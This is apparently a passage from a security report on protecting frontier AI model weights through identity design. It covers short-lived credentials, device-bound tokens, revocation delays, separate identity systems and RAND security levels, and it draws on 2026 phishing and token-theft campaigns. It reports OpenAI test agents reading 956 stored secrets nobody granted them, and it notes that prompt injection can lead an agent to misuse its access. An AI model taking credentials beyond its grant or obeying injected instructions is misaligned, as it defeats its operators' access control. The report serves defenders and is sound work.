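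A short lifetime is weaker protection against a thief who acts immediately. If the checkpoint is 4 terabytes and the cluster can read 10 gigabytes a second, loading takes 400 seconds. A thief who steals the credential when the cloud issues it has 900 seconds to use it. Over a connection of 1 gigabyte a second, the thief can copy 900 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the checkpoint. At the cluster's own speed, the thief can copy all of it with more than eight minutes left. The storage system should therefore also refuse connections from outside the cluster, and the cluster should block large outgoing transfers.

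### Loose rules for build pipelines

Short-lived credentials move much of the risk from the secret to the rule for issuing it, and that rule can easily be too broad. For example, GitHub can give each run of a build pipeline a signed token that names the repository and, usually, the branch (the version of the code) it came from. A cloud service can accept this token instead of a stored key. But GitHub signs tokens for all its users with the same issuer name, so a rule that checks only the signature and issuer would also accept runs from outside the lab.

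| What the cloud service checks | Who can get the credential |
|---|---|
| Issuer and audience only | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| The lab's organization name, with any repository | Anyone who can run a pipeline in any of the lab's repositories |
| One repository, with any branch | Anyone who can add a branch there, before a colleague reviews the code |
| One repository and its protected release branch | Only runs of code that has passed the branch's review rules |

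In 2023, Datadog found Amazon cloud accounts with the broadest of these rules, including one belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service. An outsider could have obtained a valid credential by creating a repository and running a pipeline, without stealing anything.

Even the narrowest rule leaves a gap, because a pipeline often downloads outside software while it runs, and that software can use the pipeline's identity. A lab should separate the step that needs cloud access from the steps that install and test other people's code. It should also prevent build pipelines from reading model weights, since they rarely need them to package software.

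### A compromised machine or issuer

Attestation depends on the machine that performs it. An intruder with full control of a cluster machine can give the helper program false information, or copy the credentials it has already obtained for jobs on that machine. The intruder at Fireworks reached development machines and ran an unauthorized program on them. If an issuer's rules check only which machine a request comes from, a program like that would receive the same credentials as legitimate work.

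A lab can limit this damage by letting each machine request identities only for the jobs currently assigned to it. It can also reserve separate machines for jobs that load frontier weights, so that an intruder who gets in through a small experiment lands on a machine with no such job to impersonate. Neither measure protects a checkpoint that a legitimate job on the compromised machine is reading, because the intruder can copy the checkpoint from memory once the job has loaded it.

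The issuer is a new single point of failure. Someone who steals its signing key can create a credential for any job, and someone who can edit its rules can obtain one without the key. The lab needs to protect this key as it would an identity provider's token-signing key, preferably in a hardware security module. It should also require a second person to approve changes to any rule that grants access to model weights. If administrators log in to the issuer through the office identity provider, an intruder who controls that provider may be able to change the rules.

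An outage at the issuer also prevents programs from renewing their credentials. A program that renews its credential halfway through a lifetime of *L* minutes can keep working for between *L*/2 and *L* minutes after the issuer fails. With a 15-minute credential, engineers have between 7.5 and 15 minutes to restore the issuer. A one-hour credential gives them at least 30 minutes, but a thief could also use it for longer. A lab can avoid most outages by running several copies of the issuer. Engineers should avoid keeping a permanent key as a backup, because it would bring back the problem the issuer was supposed to solve.

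Some products accept only permanent keys. A lab can keep these keys in a managed secret store, replace them automatically and restrict which network addresses may use them. The lab also needs a record of where each key is used, because after a serious breach it may have to find and replace them all.

### Separate identities for AI agents

AI agents complicate machine identity because they often act for a person. The easiest way to set one up is to let it use that person's session or keys. The agent then has all of the person's permissions, and the logs may show only the person's name. An administrator who wants to stop the agent may have to lock out the employee too. Agents can also obtain credentials that nobody gave them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's own test agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's systems in July 2026.

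Standards bodies began work on agent identity in 2026, largely by adapting existing methods. In February, NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to test standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE for agents. In March, Kasselman and colleagues submitted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It began as their own proposal, not an agreed standard. The draft treats an agent as a kind of program with its own identifier and credentials, and uses OAuth to give it permission to act for a person.

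OAuth has had a suitable format, called token exchange, since 2020. The agent presents proof of its identity along with a token from the researcher, and receives a new token that names both. The subject field contains the researcher's identifier, and an "act" field, short for actor, contains the agent's. An application can then allow only what both may do. If the researcher can read code, training logs and weights, but the agent can read only code and logs, the agent can't open the weights on the researcher's behalf. It also can't use its own access to show the researcher anything the researcher may not see.

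This works only if the application checks both fields. Many applications check only the subject, so they would give the agent all of the researcher's access. Chains of agents are harder to restrict. When one agent passes a task to another, the token can list both, but under the standard, applications must base their decisions only on the person and the current agent. The lab therefore has to reduce the permissions each time an agent hands over a task.

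An agent that runs on a schedule, with no person involved, should have its own permissions and a named employee responsible for it. When that employee leaves, the lab can assign a new owner or shut the agent down. Each run also needs its own identifier. If a hundred copies of an agent share an identifier, investigators can't tell which copy opened a file, and stopping one copy means stopping all.

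Attestation can establish which agent is running, but not whose instructions it is following. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The agent may then misuse its access while presenting a valid credential. A lab should therefore set an agent's permissions based on what an attacker could do with them, and an agent that reads outside material should have no route to the weights.

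## Binding sessions to devices and revoking access quickly

Most of the stolen tokens described so far worked on the thief's own computer. A lab can tie a token to one device so that a copy fails on any other. It can also have applications end a session soon after an alarm. Both measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen session, but someone who reaches model weights may need less than an hour to copy them.

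### Tying a token to a device

Methods for binding a token differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps.

1. When an employee logs in, the laptop creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the laptop's security chip, which signs with it but never releases it.
2. The laptop sends the public key to the identity provider, with a signature proving that it holds the private one.
3. The provider puts a hash of the public key into the token and signs the whole token. A thief can't substitute another key without invalidating the provider's signature.
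4. To use or renew the token, the laptop signs something new, such as a random number from the server or the address and time of the request.
5. The server checks that the public key matches the hash in the token and that the new signature came from the matching private key.

A thief who copies only the token fails this check. If Okta had required it on every request, the session tokens in its support files would have been useless to the intruder. Some methods check only when the token is renewed, so a stolen copy works until it expires.

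### Four methods and their gaps

Two of the main methods are internet standards for OAuth tokens. Mutual TLS, defined in RFC 8705 (2020), uses the certificate that a program presents when it opens an encrypted connection. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), defined in RFC 9449 (2023), instead adds a small signed statement to each request. Google developed Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) for browser cookies, and Microsoft offers Token Protection for Entra ID.

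| Method | What it binds | When the device proves it has the key | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | Access tokens and some refresh tokens | On each connection | Mainly between servers, for example in banking |
| DPoP | Access tokens and some refresh tokens | On each request | Applications and interfaces that support it; Okta and Keycloak can issue the tokens |
| DBSC | Browser session cookies | When a short-lived cookie needs renewal | Chrome on Windows and macOS, on websites that support it |
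| Token Protection | The sign-in tokens a device uses to get access tokens from Entra ID | When the device requests an access token | Some Microsoft services, mainly through desktop applications on Windows |

Mutual TLS works well for training jobs, which can use the certificates SPIRE issues, but less well for employees, because browsers handle client certificates awkwardly. Many companies also decrypt traffic at a load balancer before it reaches the application, and the load balancer must then reliably pass on the certificate's details.

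DPoP avoids the load balancer problem because the proof travels inside the request. However, the standard does not require keys to be stored in hardware, so malware may be able to copy a key that an application keeps in an ordinary file. The signature also covers only the address of the request, not its contents.

DBSC is the newest of the four. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that Chrome creates the key pair during login and stores the private key in secure hardware if the device has it. Scott Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* dates the gradual rollout to Chrome 145 on Windows and Chrome 147 on macOS. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on May 28 that the feature was on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows. This protects a lab's Google sessions,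 but its Okta or GitHub sessions remain unbound unless those services also add support.

Microsoft's 2025 documentation listed Exchange, SharePoint and Teams among the services that Token Protection covered. Token Protection did not cover browser sessions, so even if a lab enforced it for a laptop's desktop applications, an attacker could still steal a session cookie from the laptop's browser.

The four methods often don't cover storage for model weights. Amazon's temporary credentials, for example, include a secret that a program uses to sign each request, but a thief who copies the whole credential can sign requests too. A lab has to restrict such credentials by network address instead.

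### Stolen sessions at 79 organizations

Between July 14 and September 22, 2026, an attacker used stolen tokens to enter 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organizations. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress counted 497 successful sign-ins and more than 200,000 failed attempts.

The attacker obtained many of the tokens through fake login pages that relayed everything between the victim and Microsoft. Victims saw Microsoft's real login page through the relay, which kept the token issued after they completed the second factor. Other victims entered a code on Microsoft's real site. This technique, device code phishing, abuses a login method for televisions and printers, in which a login starts on one device and a person approves it on another.

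Markovic (2026), in *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed*, reports that the attacker was using one stolen session 12 minutes after the victim reached the second-factor prompt, and another after four minutes. The attacker hid emails from their recipients and used one mailbox to send a payroll request to an outside accountant. The aim was apparently fraud, and nothing suggests that the attacker was looking for research or model weights.

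Token Protection would probably have blocked many of these sign-ins where it applied, because the attacker did not have a key from the victim's laptop. DBSC offers less protection against a relay. The relay logs in to Microsoft's server as the browser, so it could create its own key and bind the session to itself. Hardware security keys stop a relay on a fake site, but they don't stop device code phishing, which uses the genuine site, as the false Data Loader calls did.

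### Attackers who register their own devices

The attacker also registered at least 48 fake computers in victims' Entra ID directories. A registered device can request new tokens after the stolen session ends, and it stays in the directory until someone deletes it. At 19 organizations, the attacker replaced the victim's second factor within three hours of the first sign-in.

A larger campaign followed in November. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations*, reports that Huntress found 468 rogue devices linked to 326 user identities. The attacker used device code phishing to get tokens. A script then registered a device and received a Primary Refresh Token, which Windows computers use for single sign-on to Microsoft services. This token kept working after the victim changed their password and could satisfy login rules that admit only registered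 devices.

A Primary Refresh Token is normally bound to the device that requested it, but here that device belonged to the attacker, so Token Protection alone would probably accept the token. Binding shows that the same device is still using a token, but someone has to decide separately whether to trust that device.

Microsoft (2026) reports that another group, which it calls Storm-2945, has also used phishing since February to register devices and collect Microsoft 365 data. Huntress' *Inside Knight Office, a New M365 AiTM Phishing Kit* describes an intruder who registered a device and then added a Windows Hello key to the victim's account. These keys are a login method that normally resists phishing.

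A lab can make this harder by blocking device code logins wherever nobody needs them and requiring a hardware security key to register a device. For sensitive systems, it should accept only computers that it has issued and still manages, because registration alone is too weak a test. Every new device should also trigger an alert. In the November campaign, the fake computers had no hardware identifiers and reported a Windows version that Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2021, so comparing them with the lab's equipment list would have exposed them. A more careful attacker could invent plausible details, but the fake computer would still be missing from the list.

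### Malware and forged tokens

Malware on the employee's own laptop can use a session without copying anything. It can open pages in the browser or request a signature from the security chip, and the server receives requests from the right device with the right key. An AI coding agent that follows hidden instructions in a document creates the same problem.

Binding sessions to devices is still useful against malware. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that copies cookies from the browser or waits for the user to log in to new accounts, then sends the tokens to the attacker. If the tokens work only on the user's laptop, the attacker has to keep operating there, where security software may notice. The attacker also loses access when the user turns the laptop off.

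A forged token defeats binding more completely. Someone who has stolen the token-signing key can create a new key pair on their own computer and put the hash of its public key into the forged token, so every check in the sequence above succeeds. To detect the forgery, an application would need a proof it can check without trusting the provider.

### Telling applications that an account is closed

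When binding fails, a lab has to end the intruder's access, including any open application sessions. The OpenID Foundation created the Shared Signals Framework to let the identity provider promptly notify applications of changes.

The framework defines how to send security events, and two companion standards define the events themselves. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes during a session, such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a laptop that no longer meets the company's rules. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) includes the event for a disabled account. The foundation approved final versions of all three in September 2025.

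Suppose an administrator disables an account after an alarm.

1. The document library has already subscribed to events from the identity provider and specified which types it wants.
2. The provider creates a message with the employee's identifier, the event type and the time, addresses it to the library, and signs it.
3. The provider sends the message to the library over an encrypted connection. Alternatively, the library can collect waiting messages at regular intervals, which adds to the delay.
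4. The library checks the signature, the sender and the intended audience, then confirms receipt.
5. The library finds the employee's sessions and ends them.

The confirmation in step 4 shows only that the message arrived. The standards leave the response to the application, so the library could record the event and keep the session open. A lab should therefore test each important application by disabling a trial account and measuring how long its session stays open.

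If an application doesn't subscribe, the provider can't end the session. An administrator may be able to end it from the application's own console, but this takes longer and requires knowing which applications the employee used. Otherwise, the intruder can keep using the session until it expires, perhaps days later. Labs can shorten these sessions, though employees will have to log in more often.

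An attacker who controls the identity provider can also stop it from sending events, or send false ones that lock out the security team. The weights environment should have a way to end sessions that still works when the identity provider is compromised.

### Documented delays

Microsoft has its own system for quickly ending access to services such as Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, called continuous access evaluation. Its documentation gives these delays:

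| Change | Time until it takes effect |
|---|---|
| The user moves to a network address that the rules forbid | Immediate |
| An administrator disables the account, resets the password or revokes the user's sessions | Up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes a group or a login rule | Up to a day, though some rule changes take about two hours |
| Any of these, in an application that doesn't take part | Usually when the access token expires, 60 to 90 minutes after issue |

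The second row matters most in an emergency. The third is easy to overlook. An administrator who removes an intruder from a privileged group should also revoke the intruder's sessions, because the group change may otherwise not take effect for hours.

Microsoft lets access tokens for participating applications last up to 28 hours because it expects to revoke them early if something goes wrong. The longer lifetime reduces interruptions when the identity provider is briefly unavailable. But if the revocation signal doesn't reach an application, a thief may be able to use a stolen token for a day instead of an hour.

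Coralogix's *Evil Token* puts the lifetime of a Microsoft refresh token at 90 days, renewed with each use. Microsoft observed a group it calls Storm-2755 using stolen sessions about every 30 minutes until somebody revoked them. When the group stopped using the sessions, the tokens became inactive after about 30 days.

Revoking tokens is only part of the cleanup. *Widespread Token-Spraying Attacks Target Microsoft 365 Accounts* (Palmer, 2026) relays advice to revoke sessions, reset the password, and check registered devices, second factors and inbox rules. If the security team misses a rogue device, the intruder can use it to get another token.

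Detection often takes longer than revocation, and sometimes never happens. Among organizations affected by the November campaign, 36 had connected Microsoft Defender to Huntress, and Defender raised an incident for 25 of their 47 victims. WorkOS took five days to notice the AI agent in its sales tool.

### The speed of Storm-0940

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 21, 2026) describes attacks by Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, the AI hacking framework that was also involved in the WorkOS incident. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that in several cases Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization.

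Microsoft also reported a peak of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) gives this rate for two different operations. In the first, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations and failed more than 151,000 times in four days. That averages about 26 failures a minute, so the peak was unusual. The guessing did not succeed, and so many failures should be easy to notice.

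The other operation was more dangerous. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' IT, and its Cloud Backup service had permission to read customers' Microsoft 365 data. Storm-0940 tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants with stolen credentials for this service. At 2,900 attempts a minute, it could have tried each tenant once in under 50 seconds.

Binding employees' sessions to their laptops would not have helped these customers. Burke (2026) explains in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* that the group signed in through applications customers had already approved, so no employee had to log in. In some tenants, the group's AI agents added new credentials to applications, and these credentials could keep working after the customer dealt with the original one. ConnectWise suspended the service on October 17, two days after Storm-0940 began targeting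 it, according to Kapko's dates.

It is unclear how many tenants the group entered. Huntress saw sign-in attempts at more than 1,000 tenants, and they appeared to succeed at more than 300. Some of those tenants did not have the application, so the sign-in may not have given access to anything. The degree of automation is also uncertain. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* finds the company's records consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent, but describes scripted tools directed by a human operator.

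*ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) cites an even faster attack, a Microsoft case in which an AI agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to stealing data in five minutes.

### How much a thief can copy

A stolen token gives access until it expires or until the lab detects the theft and revokes it, whichever comes first. Let *L* be the token's remaining life, *D* the delay before detection and *R* the further delay before revocation takes effect. The exposure *E* is

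E = min(L, D + R)

Suppose a stolen access token has 75 minutes left. The security team notices after 20 minutes, and revocation takes another 15, the longest delay that Microsoft's documentation gives for a disabled account. The thief then has access for 35 minutes instead of 75. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can move about 2.6 terabytes in that time.

| Situation | L | D | R | Exposure | Data at 10 Gb/s |
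|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 75 min | 20 min | 15 min | 35 min | 2.6 TB |
| Revocation is immediate | 75 min | 20 min | 0 | 20 min | 1.5 TB |
| The application doesn't receive the event | 75 min | 20 min | None before expiry | 75 min | 5.6 TB |
| The token has only 10 minutes left | 10 min | 20 min | 15 min | 10 min | 0.75 TB |
| The thief can keep renewing the token, and the team notices after a day | No fixed end | 1,440 min | 15 min | 1,455 min | 109 TB |

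The checkpoint in the earlier training example was 4 terabytes. In 35 minutes, the thief could copy about two-thirds of it, and at twice the speed, all of it in less than 27 minutes. At the original speed, even immediate revocation would leave the thief with more than a third of the file. Part of a model is much less useful than all of it, but a thief who can steal another token may be able to copy the rest later.

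The formula can also underestimate the exposure because some storage services check a credential only when a download begins, so a transfer already in progress can continue after the credential expires. Amazon's storage service treats time-limited download links this way. The security team may therefore need to cut the network connection as well as revoke the token. The formula covers only one token, so the calculation starts again if the intruder has registered a device or added a credential to an application.

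Fast revocation works better against attacks that need several steps. In one case from the summer campaign, the attacker took almost 51 minutes to add an authenticator app to a hijacked account. A lab that met the 35-minute timetable would have ended the session first. Such a lab might also interrupt an intruder who needs three hours to gain administrator rights, if an early step triggers an alarm.

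A thief with a token that can read weights can start copying them immediately. Shortening token lifetimes helps, but limiting transfer speed matters more. If the lab limited outgoing traffic from the weights environment to 100 megabits a second, the thief could copy only about 26 gigabytes in 35 minutes, less than 1% of the checkpoint. Copying all of it would take 3.7 days, which gives the security team a realistic chance to respond. Without such a limit, a lab should assume that a thief can finish before revocation takes effect, and should design the weights environment so that a stolen office session cannot open the files.

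## A separate identity system for the weights environment

A lab can prevent a stolen corporate login from exposing its model weights by using a separate identity system for the weights environment. No chain of logins, grants, resets or administrator rights should lead from the corporate identity system to the weights environment. Someone who completely controls the corporate directory, identity provider and signing keys should still be unable to log in as a person or program that can read the weights, or to change who can read them.

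Checking the list of people who may open the weight files isn't enough, because someone who isn't on it may be able to reset a listed person's password.

### Finding the paths in a small lab

Security teams look for such chains by drawing an access graph. Each point is an account, group, computer, application or key, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can gain control of B. The program BloodHound draws these graphs for Active Directory. According to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), both attackers and administrators use the graphs, and BloodHound looks for the path with the fewest steps because each step is another chance for the attacker to fail or be noticed. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, cites a finding that about 70% of users in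 surveyed networks had a path to the most privileged accounts and systems.

Suppose a fictional lab keeps its weights in cloud storage, and 20 researchers open them with their office logins. Its graph has four paths to the weights:

1. A researcher's office session leads straight to the storage through single sign-on.
2. A help-desk account leads to a researcher's account, because the help desk can reset passwords and second factors, and from there to the storage.
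3. An office identity administrator's account leads to the cloud account that contains the storage, because the administrator can take ownership of it.
4. A coding agent leads to the code repository, because an employee granted it access. The repository leads to the build pipeline, the pipeline to the training jobs, and the jobs to the storage.

The lab first gives the 20 researchers new accounts at a separate identity provider and sets the storage to reject office tokens, so an office session no longer gives access to it.

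The help desk has no rights at the new provider, but it can still get into the new accounts as long as their recovery links go to office email. It can reset a researcher's office account, open the mailbox and use the link. To prevent this, the lab turns off email recovery and replaces lost security keys in person.

The administrator can still get into the storage, because changing the login did not change who owns the cloud account. The lab moves the storage to a new cloud account that office administrators don't own, and sets the owner's recovery address to one outside office email.

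The code path is the hardest to close, because training jobs need code. The lab stops the office pipeline from deploying to the training cluster. Engineers instead copy a version of the code into the weights environment, review it there and sign it with their weights accounts, and the cluster runs only signed code. An intruder in the office repository can still get a harmful change into the cluster if the reviewer misses it. The lab has met its goal for identity, but it still has to treat outside code as dangerous.

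If the lab had stopped after buying the new identity provider, it would have closed one path out of four.

To check the result, the security team can search backwards from the weights. It lists everything that can read the weights, adds everything that can control an item on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. If the final list contains anything from the corporate identity system, there is still a path from that system to the weights.

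Companies often can't remove every risky permission they find in an existing directory, because daily work depends on some of them. A lab that builds a new weights environment has an easier task, since it starts with no permissions and can require a reason for each one before adding it.

### How the two systems become connected again

In the fictional lab, the backward search also finds the office laptops that researchers use to log in to the new provider. The office device management service can install software on those laptops, and that software could use a session a researcher has open in the weights environment. Ngo describes a similar mistake in Active Directory, where an administrator logs in to an ordinary computer and so creates a path from it to the most privileged systems. These paths appear and disappear as people log in and out, so a graph drawn one day may miss a path that exists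 the next.

Researchers therefore need a separate computer for working with weights, and office staff must not be able to manage it. Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* gives the same rule for administrators' workstations, which less trusted computers should not control.

Personnel systems can also reconnect the two identity systems. Many companies use personnel systems to create accounts and change group memberships automatically. If the personnel system can also update the weights directory, an intruder in it can create a record for a fake employee and give that employee access to the weights.

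Cloud groups can feed an on-premises directory in a similar way. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records a preview feature that lets only Entra's synchronization service change selected Active Directory groups. This stops on-premises administrators from bypassing the company's approval process. But if one of those groups controls access to weights, whoever runs the cloud tenant decides who belongs to the group.

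An instruction to disable an account is the one automatic message that the weights directory can accept fairly safely from the personnel system. An intruder could use such an instruction to lock researchers out, but not to get in.

The same person may administer both the office identity system and the one for the weights. Separate accounts, security keys and computers limit what an intruder gains by stealing one of that person's accounts, but they don't help if the administrator keeps the recovery codes for both systems in the office password manager. A large lab can appoint a different administrator for each system. A small lab may not have enough qualified staff to do that, but it can at least prevent any office global administrator from changing access to the weights without a second person's approval.

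Backup services are easy to overlook, and they often have permission to read everything they copy. If administrators reach the backup console through office sign-on, an intruder who compromises that sign-on can restore a copy of the weights elsewhere without touching the original storage. The weights environment should encrypt its backups before they leave, using a key that stays inside.

Security software can cause the same problem. Many products let their administrators run commands on the computers they monitor, so an attacker could use an office security console to get into the training cluster. Leaving the software out is a poor solution, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, calls for detection tools on all networks and devices. A lab can instead run a separate console inside the weights environment and send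 copies of the logs out. At SL4, RAND recommends protecting logs in hardware, for example with a one-way link to a separate network, so that an intruder can't edit them.

### Four ways to arrange logins

A lab can choose among four main designs for logins to the weights environment:

- It can keep one tenant and apply stricter rules to weights, such as separate accounts, approved computers and a new login for each visit.
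- It can open a second tenant at the same vendor, with its own administrators and no connection to the office tenant.
- It can run its own identity provider inside the weights environment and accept no logins from other providers.
- It can do without a login service and give each person and machine a certificate, with the private key held in a smart card or security chip.

A login with a certificate could work like this:

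1. The researcher inserts a card into a weights workstation and enters a PIN.
2. A gateway in front of the storage sends the card a random number.
3. The card signs the number. The private key never leaves the card.
4. The gateway checks the signature and the certificate, then confirms that the card's public key is on a local list of approved keys.
5. The gateway opens an encrypted connection to that workstation. The session ends with the connection, and the thief has no token to copy to another computer.

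The local list protects against an attacker who steals the key that the lab uses to sign certificates. The attacker could make a new certificate that looks genuine, but its public key would not be on the list.

The table compares the designs when the attacker starts outside the weights environment and the lab has removed the connections described above.

| Attack | Stricter rules in one tenant | Second tenant, same vendor | Own provider, no federation | Hardware-held certificates |
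|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen office session | Partly stops it: rules can require a new login, but some interfaces may not apply them | Stops it: the second tenant rejects office sessions | Stops it: the provider rejects office sessions | Stops it: the thief doesn't have the card |
| Rogue grant in the office tenant | Partly stops it: reviewers can refuse a grant, but an administrator can approve one for the whole tenant | Stops it: the grant has no effect in the other tenant | Stops it: the provider doesn't have to support grants | Stops it: the system has no grants |
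| Stolen signing key from the office vendor | Fails: the storage trusts tokens signed with that key | Uncertain: the vendor may sign for both tenants with one key | Stops it: the storage trusts a different key | Stops it: the storage accepts no tokens |
| Takeover of the office directory | Fails: an administrator can change the rules | Stops it: office administrators have no rights in the other tenant | Stops it: office administrators have no rights at the provider | Stops it: office administrators can't edit the list of approved keys |
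| Vendor-wide flaw | Fails: the vendor's software enforces the rules | Fails: the vendor's software separates the tenants | Stops it: logins don't use the vendor's software | Stops it: logins don't use the vendor's software |
| Leaked machine credential, such as a permanent storage key | Fails: the storage accepts the key without a login | Fails: the storage still accepts the key | Fails: the storage still accepts the key | Stops it, if machines also use certificates: their keys can't leave the chip |

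Stricter rules are the cheapest option, and a lab can introduce them within days, but they can't meet the goal because an office global administrator can remove them. A second tenant stops three of the six attacks outright and is probably the best value for a lab that mainly expects attacks from criminals. A lab that expects attacks from an intelligence agency has more reason to stop depending on the office vendor.

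In the first three designs, the lab also has to replace permanent storage keys with short-lived credentials.

The two designs without an outside vendor create new targets. A lab that runs its own provider must protect the provider's signing key and fix flaws in its software. With certificates, an intruder who can edit the gateway's list can add their own card. But the gateway does a much simpler job than a full identity provider, so the lab has less software to defend. Certificates suit an environment with a few dozen users and a handful of systems. A full provider is more practical if researchers need to log in to many applications there.

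### Joining, losing a key and leaving

Without corporate sign-on, the lab has to decide for itself how people get access to the weights environment and how they lose it. A new researcher could join as follows:

1. The head of the project requests access for the researcher, with a reason and an end date.
2. Two members of the weights security team meet the researcher in person. They check an identity document and confirm the job with the personnel department.
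3. The researcher receives two hardware keys. Each generates its own private key, and the system checks that both are approved models.
4. The team adds the two public keys to the weights directory. The researcher keeps one hardware key, and the team locks the other in a safe.

The check in step 3 excludes passkeys that sync between devices. A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. Apple and Google, for example, can store one in a cloud account, and anyone who took over that account might get the passkey too. trackr.live's *Microsoft’s passwordless-by-default shift* explains that synced passkeys can't supply attestation, the evidence of what kind of device holds a key. An Entra ID tenant that requires attestation therefore accepts only passkeys that stay on one device.

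A researcher who loses a key reports the loss, and the team disables the key at once. The researcher then collects the spare in person. The team should never restore access in response to a phone call or an email, because criminals have often talked help desks into resetting accounts. Someone who is traveling may have to wait several days.

RAND goes further at SL5 and allows no alternative way to recover a key that protects the weights, so a lab that loses the key also loses the data. A lab that follows this rule needs more than one protected copy of a model, each with a different key, or a single accident could destroy the model.

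When someone leaves the lab, closing their office account doesn't close their weights account. The automatic message from the personnel system can disable it, and the team should also collect the hardware key. In case both steps fail, access should expire on its own. The EU code calls for a check of who has access at least every six months. If the lab relied on that check alone, a forgotten account would stay open for about three months on average. If access expires every 30 days unless the project head renews it, the average falls to 15 days.

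### Emergency accounts and the WorkOS outage

Administrators also need a way in when the normal login system fails, which can happen without an attack. WorkOS's *Service disruption on October 20, 2025* (2025) describes a regional outage at Amazon Web Services that began to affect the company at 06:50 UTC. For the next two and a half hours, half of single sign-on requests failed, as did all requests to AuthKit, WorkOS's product for hosted login pages. WorkOS could not reach its databases, partly because the software that connected to them got its credentials through Amazon's identity service, which had failed.

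AuthKit had another outage that evening that lasted almost seven hours. About 70% of requests failed at the peak. WorkOS first blamed its hosting provider and took nearly five hours to find the real cause, a vendor whose service WorkOS used to turn product features on and off. People already logged in through AuthKit could keep working, but many others couldn't log in.

WorkOS promised to run its services in several regions and to keep logins working when its main database is down. A customer was unlikely to predict that a feature-switching service could stop its employees from logging in. A separate identity provider can keep the weights environment accessible during an office outage, but only if it doesn't rely on the same cloud region, network or suppliers.

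Microsoft advises customers to keep at least two emergency accounts that don't depend on an on-premises directory or an outside identity provider. The guidance covers how to protect and test them:

- The accounts use a different login method from the one administrators normally use, so that one failure doesn't disable both.
- Staff keep the security keys in fireproof safes in separate locations and use them only on a designated secure computer.
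- Every login triggers an alert, and a team reviews what the person did.
- Administrators test the accounts at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. They also change the safe's combination when someone with access leaves.

Microsoft also tells customers to exempt these accounts from login rules that could block them in an emergency. This makes sense for regaining access, but it removes protections from accounts that can change almost anything in a tenant, so the security keys and the safes have to provide most of the protection.

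The weights environment needs its own emergency accounts, with credentials kept in different safes from the office ones. Otherwise, someone who opens an office safe can get into both systems. These accounts should be able to repair the identity system but not read weights. This separation is imperfect because a person who can repair permissions can usually also grant them. Opening the safe should therefore require two people from different teams.

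A lab can also accept more login downtime in the weights environment than in its office systems. If running jobs can still renew their credentials, a few hours without new logins will delay some experiments but won't stop training. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability and would not let engineers connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

### What the main standards require

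RAND makes its identity requirements stricter at each security level.

| Level | Main requirements for identity and access |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Single sign-on, multifactor login and a small set of defined roles |
| SL2 | A hardware key for each sensitive action, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds |
| SL3 | Dedicated machines for weights, permissions that need renewal, and two independent layers of security |
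| SL4 | Weights stored physically apart from other systems, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, no alternative way to recover keys, and eight independent layers |

RAND's definition of an independent layer comes close to requiring a separate identity provider, although RAND doesn't list one among these measures. Under that definition, each layer must remain secure even if an attacker completely defeats all the others. Two layers that trust the same identity provider would not meet it, because an intruder who controlled the provider could get through both.

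At SL3, RAND also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. It isn't clear whether this excludes a cloud identity provider, which doesn't read the weights itself but can issue a token that lets someone else read them.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access to weights by role and privilege. An attacker who compromises the directory that assigns the roles can get around this restriction by giving themselves a role with access.

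The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with AI labs and security specialists, wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft places the lab's research network behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks. Systems that handle weights directly sit in further isolated areas called weight enclaves. A cloud identity provider can't handle logins on such a network, so the lab would have to run its own identity system.

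Thiergart and colleagues also require AI chips in the enclaves to prove their identity with keys built into the hardware. The chips must authenticate one another without trusting the computers that contain them, so an intruder who controlled one of those computers could not easily pass off another device as an approved chip. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and its chapter on identification and authentication deals only with these chips. The draft does not yet specify how to enroll people or recover their accounts.

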